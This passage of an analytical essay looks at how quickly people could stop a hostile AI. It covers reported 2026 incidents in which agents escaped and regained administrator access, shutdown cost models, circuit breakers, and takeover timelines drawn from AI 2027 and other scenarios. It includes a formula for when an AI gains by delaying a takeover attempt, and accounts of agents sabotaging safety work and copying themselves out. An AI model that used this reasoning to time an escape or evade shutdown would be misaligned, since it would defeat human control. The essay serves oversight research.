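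He also separates containing a system from neutralising it. If people lift the restrictions while a copy of the system or a way back in survives, they face the same problem again. OpenAI's experience supports this, even though its agents had no plan to survive. Within two days of the company rebuilding its service, agents had set up a new message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

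The framework's main limitation is that it deliberately leaves out detection and verification, which took most of the time in 2026. A plan for cutting off computers within minutes achieves little if staff spend seven weeks thinking they have a minor problem. Gruetzemacher argues that response plans should still work when detection is poor, and he accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can decide.

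### Stops fixed in advance

Deciding beforehand can save time. Gruetzemacher's model for handling accidents is the circuit breaker, an automatic stop that slows events down so people can investigate. Nuclear reactors, power grids and stock markets all have circuit breakers.

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The halts are automatic, so nobody has to find out why prices are falling or persuade a committee to act. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days.

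Choosing the trigger for an automatic trading halt is difficult. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index briefly fell by more than 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide halt never took effect because its lowest threshold was then 10%, and revised thresholds did not come into force until 2013. In January 2016, China introduced a halt at 5%, which proved too low. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which brought the halt closer, and regulators suspended the scheme within its first week.

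A similar rule for AI tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If unauthorised internet access had automatically stopped every test with hacking tools, OpenAI would have halted them on 26 May, 46 days before the first breach. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly does this, because staff who are uncertain are now supposed to pause. The company is also working on a system that ends a test if the staff it has paged don't respond. Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers in general work the same way, so that the system ends up disconnected if the breaker itself fails.

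But a market halt is designed to be short, because 15 minutes may be enough for a panic to subside. Switching an AI system off for a while doesn't improve its behaviour. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a service, and the agents soon escaped again. A fixed stop for AI therefore needs a fixed condition for restarting, such as proof that the staff have found the cause. A stock exchange also has a single public number to use as a trigger, whereas an AI that recognised its trigger could avoid setting it off.

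### What makes stopping costly

Even a good rule is hard to follow if stopping does serious damage. A simple way to express the choice is that people should stop a system when

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. The alarm has to be convincing enough that p is larger than C ÷ H.

Suppose H, the harm from ignoring a real alarm, is $100 billion. If ending a test would cost $1 million, people should do it even if the alarm has only a one in 100,000 chance of being real. If the same AI runs a country's payments and stopping it would cost $20 billion, they should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. Gathering enough evidence for that gives the AI more time to act. In July 2026, the cost of stopping OpenAI's research model was close to the low end, because only a few staff used it and customers did not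 depend on it. The company still took 54 days to act.

Shutting down an AI becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. The service may be essential, as in a hospital or a power grid. The people who used to do the work may have left or lost the skill, and their older equipment may be gone. If many organisations use the same model, they all lose it at once and can't help one another. Responders who don't know which machines are affected may also have to shut down far more than the dangerous system. Gruetzemacher expects that a Class 2 shutdown would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly.

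It also matters who has the authority to stop a system and accept the consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each organisation to name a person who can do this, not merely recommend it. They compare the arrangement to a Toyota assembly line, where any worker can halt production without fear of punishment. OpenAI's plans after the attack include clarifying who may pause or end an activity. An engineer who can end a test may still hesitate to switch off a service that thousands of businesses use, especially if the last alarm was false.

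Preparation can lower C before an emergency. In the payments example, a backup that reduced the cost of stopping from $20 billion to $2 billion would lower the required confidence from 20% to 2%. Gruetzemacher recommends stronger food and medicine supplies and spare power capacity because leaders are more likely to approve a shutdown if they expect people to get through it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related argument that handing work to AI does not by itself take away people's control, provided they keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

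An organisation can find out whether it still has these things only by trying. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to stop a system as only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. A hospital that regularly runs for a day without its AI knows roughly what a shutdown would disrupt and which staff would have to fill in. A hospital that has never tried may have to work this out during an emergency, which would delay its response.

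## How short the transition would have to be

How quickly an AI would have to become dominant depends on who has to stop it. If engineers notice at once and can end a run themselves, the AI would have to get beyond their control within hours. If a company reacts as slowly as OpenAI did in 2026, the AI could take nearly eight weeks. If only a new law can stop it, it could perhaps take years. Some routes to control don't require speed, because nobody blocks them.

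Published scenarios give dates for an AI's progress toward dominance. The dates are guesses, but choosing them forces a writer to be specific about what happens and when. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland complains that many people talk about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

### Two takeovers with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that in March 2027 has an AI that codes better than its best engineers. By September, its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the company's algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. Staff then discover that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, which suggests that the model has been sabotaging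 the work.

In October, someone leaks the staff's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. After December, people probably have no plausible chance of keeping control. They notice nothing wrong for years, and the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

The transition is much faster in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, which gives an explicit timetable. An overnight training run happens to produce a far more capable AI than anyone expected, and it copies itself to a badly secured outside server while the researcher is asleep. On Friday it exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency. Traders notice the strange sales on Saturday, but by then the AI has cashed out and is renting computers. On Sunday it uses a bug in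 the Linux operating system to spread to about a billion devices, after which nobody can remove every copy.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Branwen's story |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | an AI that outperforms the best human coders, March 2027 | one overnight training run |
| First sign outsiders could see | leaked memo, October 2027 | strange currency sales, Saturday |
| Stopping fails | after December 2027 | Sunday |
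| Time between | about two months | about one day |
| Assumption that carries the most weight | leaders keep using a system they have been warned about | an AI can think effectively on a billion hacked devices |

In the short story, people connect the thefts, the rented computers and the infected devices on Wednesday and shut down large parts of the internet on Thursday. They take five days to respond, which is faster than any government's response to the incidents of 2026, but they had only one day to stop the AI.

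That day depends on generous assumptions. The AI must work well when spread across ordinary devices with slow connections, whereas today's largest models run on specialised chips in data centres. If it needed such chips, it would have to keep renting them, and in the story it spends $50 million an hour. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a new customer spending that much, and could cut it off.

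In *AI 2027*, people respond quickly enough. The 54 days that OpenAI took in 2026 would just have fitted into the two months after the leak, and OpenBrain's staff are faster, putting their case to the committee within about a month. They fail because they lose the vote. *AI 2027* also has an alternative ending in which the company shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. Speed matters in the scenario mainly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind, which makes caution look risky.

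An earlier sign appears in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that an older model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. By the definition used so far, the transition starts then and lasts about 11 months. A rule that stopped development at the first dangerous ability would have had nearly four times as long to work as one triggered by the signs of sabotage in September.

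These intervals are uncertain. *AI 2027* estimates that AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. If the two months changed in proportion, people would have between 12 days and ten months. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, faster than most of the team expected.

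### A scenario slowed down for the reader

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and gathers resources before it becomes superintelligent. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course from those they found plausible. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to superintelligence. The length of Sable's expansion is therefore not their estimate of how long people would have.

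In that version, outsiders might see no sign until it was too late to respond. That version depends most on the assumption that software can improve that far without waiting for new chips or long experiments, which nobody has shown. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a retelling of the story, mentions two advantages that the book gives Sable: a humanlike long-term memory and performance that improves the more machines it runs on in parallel. The notes add that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough in design.

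In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a more careful developer than Galvanic would only delay the escape until the AI was smarter. This is right if nothing else changes in the meantime. But a two-year delay would help a great deal if people used it to install better monitoring or agree on limits.

### The speed needed against each responder

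Earlier cases give a rough idea of how much response times differ:

| Who has to act | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can end a run | AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | up to three days to notice, then an hour |
| A company that misreads early signs | OpenAI, May to July 2026 | 54 days |
| A legislature | Germany's ban on cum-ex trades | at least a decade |
| Rival states | no comparable case | perhaps never |

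A two-month transition, as in *AI 2027*, would easily outpace the third but not the first two. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but none of this stops Agent-4. The German case exaggerates the problem, because legislatures can act quickly in an obvious emergency. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman Brothers' collapse. But everybody could see that banks were failing, and the danger from an AI that still seems useful would be much easier to dispute.

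Governments can also act without a new law. In the scenario, the president could have ordered one company to stop. China offers large concessions in return for a pause in November, but OpenBrain's leaders ask him why he would stop while he is winning, and he lets the race continue. An AI can keep gaining power for as long as rival governments each refuse to stop first.

Closer competition makes it harder for even a company to respond. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with three leading American companies, two of them only a month behind the first. A leader that stopped for 54 days would fall behind both. There are also more systems to stop. If each company had a 90% chance of stopping a hostile system in time, independently of the others, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 73%.

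More developers could also mean more help against a hostile AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of very powerful AI. He argues that if people had such AI too, the biological attack that kills them in 2030 would be far from certain to work. His objection is strong if people control their own AIs, but in *AI 2027* they don't. The leading Chinese AI recognises what its American rival is doing and makes a deal with it against humanity.

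### Early and late takeover attempts

Greenblatt distinguishes an AI's early takeover attempts from late ones. Early on, the AI has few resources of its own and depends on surprise. It might secretly use its developer's chips for its own purposes, escape and work with copies still inside the company, or launch cyberattacks to disrupt the human response. Even if it killed most people with a biological weapon, it would still need robots or human helpers to keep its machines running.

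In a late takeover, people have already given the AI most of what it needs. It runs factories, advises governments and perhaps commands robot armies that countries built to keep up with their rivals. If it turned on people then, they might know what was happening and still be unable to stop it. The AI therefore needs patience more than speed, and Greenblatt thinks this may be the most plausible kind of takeover.

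Branwen's AI attempts an early takeover because it fears that someone may have noticed its escape, and while there is only one copy, a single shutdown would destroy it. It knows that if nobody had noticed, it would have a better chance by hiding for years or even decades. In fact, nobody was looking for it. Agent-4, by contrast, has no reason to run away, since it expects its developers to trust it with more work, including the design of its successor.

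An AI might also hurry because, as *Can the AI afford to wait* points out, further training could change its goals before it has a chance to become dominant. That change would be a catastrophe by the AI's present standards, even though people would see only one strange goal replacing another. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that frequent retraining could therefore lead to clumsy or partial takeover attempts, which would warn people.

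The earlier comparison between acting now and waiting a year can be repeated month by month. Let s be the AI's present chance of success in percent, and suppose that it rises by 2 points a month. Let h be the chance each month that people replace the AI, retrain it or catch it. If the AI cares only about a successful takeover, it does better to wait another month when

(1 − h) × (s + 2) > s.

With h at 10%, the AI makes its attempt when its chance of success reaches 18%, so it will probably fail. With h at 2%, it waits until that chance reaches 98%. If people's defences improved faster than the AI did, its chance of success would fall each month, and it would never gain by waiting.

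The calculation ignores what the AI could get without a takeover. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic accounts of AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily, by many routes. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much less clear. If cooperating would give it 30% of what a successful takeover would, and a failed attempt would give it nothing, it does better to cooperate than to attempt a takeover with an 18% chance of success.

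Surviving an early attempt could also make people overconfident. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI with a 10% chance of succeeding might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. But people who had defeated that AI would still face a new situation when a later one had a 95% chance. Greenblatt worries that people might not learn from the first attempt, since anything short of massive damage may look like an odd malfunction and not provoke a strong response.

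### Losing control without a sudden takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a loss of control that takes years and needs no secret plan at first. AI gets better at improving whatever people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, which can fall without people becoming safer. As companies and governments rely on such systems, their decisions serve the measures more and the real aims less, until people can no longer understand the systems well enough to steer them.

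The second half of his account is more abrupt. Some AI systems learn to seek influence because appearing useful earns them more of it, and they spread through the economy. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack causes many systems to fail at once, and people can't recover because they depend on those systems. The final collapse could be quick, but only because the dependence had built up slowly over years.

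The best objection is that people are used to dealing with bad measures. When teachers teach to the test, parents complain and schools change the test, and AI could help people find such problems sooner. This works as long as someone can tell the measure from the goal. Parents can see whether their child can read, but they may be unable to judge whether an AI's economic plan will serve them well in 20 years.

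*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing how people could lose power without any AI seeking it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles instead, institutions have less reason to care what people want. These changes can reinforce one another. A company that employs hardly anyone may lobby for laws that suit its machines, and those laws then make human workers even less necessary.

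A process like this could take decades. Each step could be legal and popular, and there might be no alarming event to prompt a response.

However, people don't lose all their power when they stop being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in democracies try hard to please them because they vote. Shareholders can own a company without working for it. AI systems that obeyed ordinary people could also warn them about the trend and help them organise against it. This objection is strong as long as officials and courts still enforce election results and property rights. If AI systems that answered only to a few companies or ministries took over that enforcement, votes might no longer have much effect.

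### When people decide not to stop

People may also see the whole transition and let it happen because they profit from it. In *AI 2027*, the AI's factories spread in 2028 and 2029 through special economic zones with few regulations. When the zones fill up, the AI easily gets permission for more, because early investors have become trillionaires. Senior officials talk to the AI for hours a day and would feel crippled without it. In this part of the scenario, the transition doesn't have to be short, because nobody with the power to stop it wants to.

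The longer the AI waits, the less likely people are to stop it, because a shutdown becomes more disruptive and each month without an incident makes the danger seem smaller. In the scenario, people who predicted disaster are mocked. An AI that expected this would have little reason to risk a sudden attack.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work after incidents that did limited damage, and local protests stopped some data-centre projects. Even in *AI 2027*, 60% of the public disapproves of OpenBrain in July 2027. So people don't accept every profitable technology. But the companies paused tests and training, not services that hospitals and governments needed every day, so their pauses are weak evidence of what would happen later.

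### Fast growth that people can still stop

An AI could also become superintelligent extremely fast without becoming dominant. In the scenario, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, is better than the best people at every kind of thinking by December 2027. It considers an open coup but rejects it because people could probably still switch it off.

An AI system is easiest to stop while it depends on a few data centres. OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's computing power for AI, and officials plan an emergency shutdown system for its data centres. China has put more than half of its own AI computing power on one site. People could stop a hostile system confined to such sites by cutting the electricity, however clever it was. A rival government might also cut the power. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi warns that a country expecting a competitor to build superintelligence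 might consider anything up to war to prevent it.

The strongest objection is that an AI can be copied. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal a 2.5-terabyte model by taking about 4% of it from each of 25 servers, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. A hostile AI with similar access could copy itself out just as quickly.

An escaped copy would need computers too, but perhaps not many. OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of an earlier model on 6% of its computing power, so 0.06% would be enough for 2,500. They could do a lot of hacking and planning. They could not easily train a better successor, however, because that takes far more computing power. OpenBrain spends another quarter of its total on experiments. An escaped system might therefore keep its abilities but no longer improve quickly, which would give people more time to find it.

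A shutdown system would also have to work when people needed it. Greenblatt points out that a remote switch for a robot army must accept human signals but resist tampering by the AI, and these requirements conflict. Data centres are simpler to shut down because somebody can walk in and cut the power, but people still have to know when to do it. Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity when the staff begin to suspect it, so they would be relying on Agent-4 itself to tell them if it had escaped.
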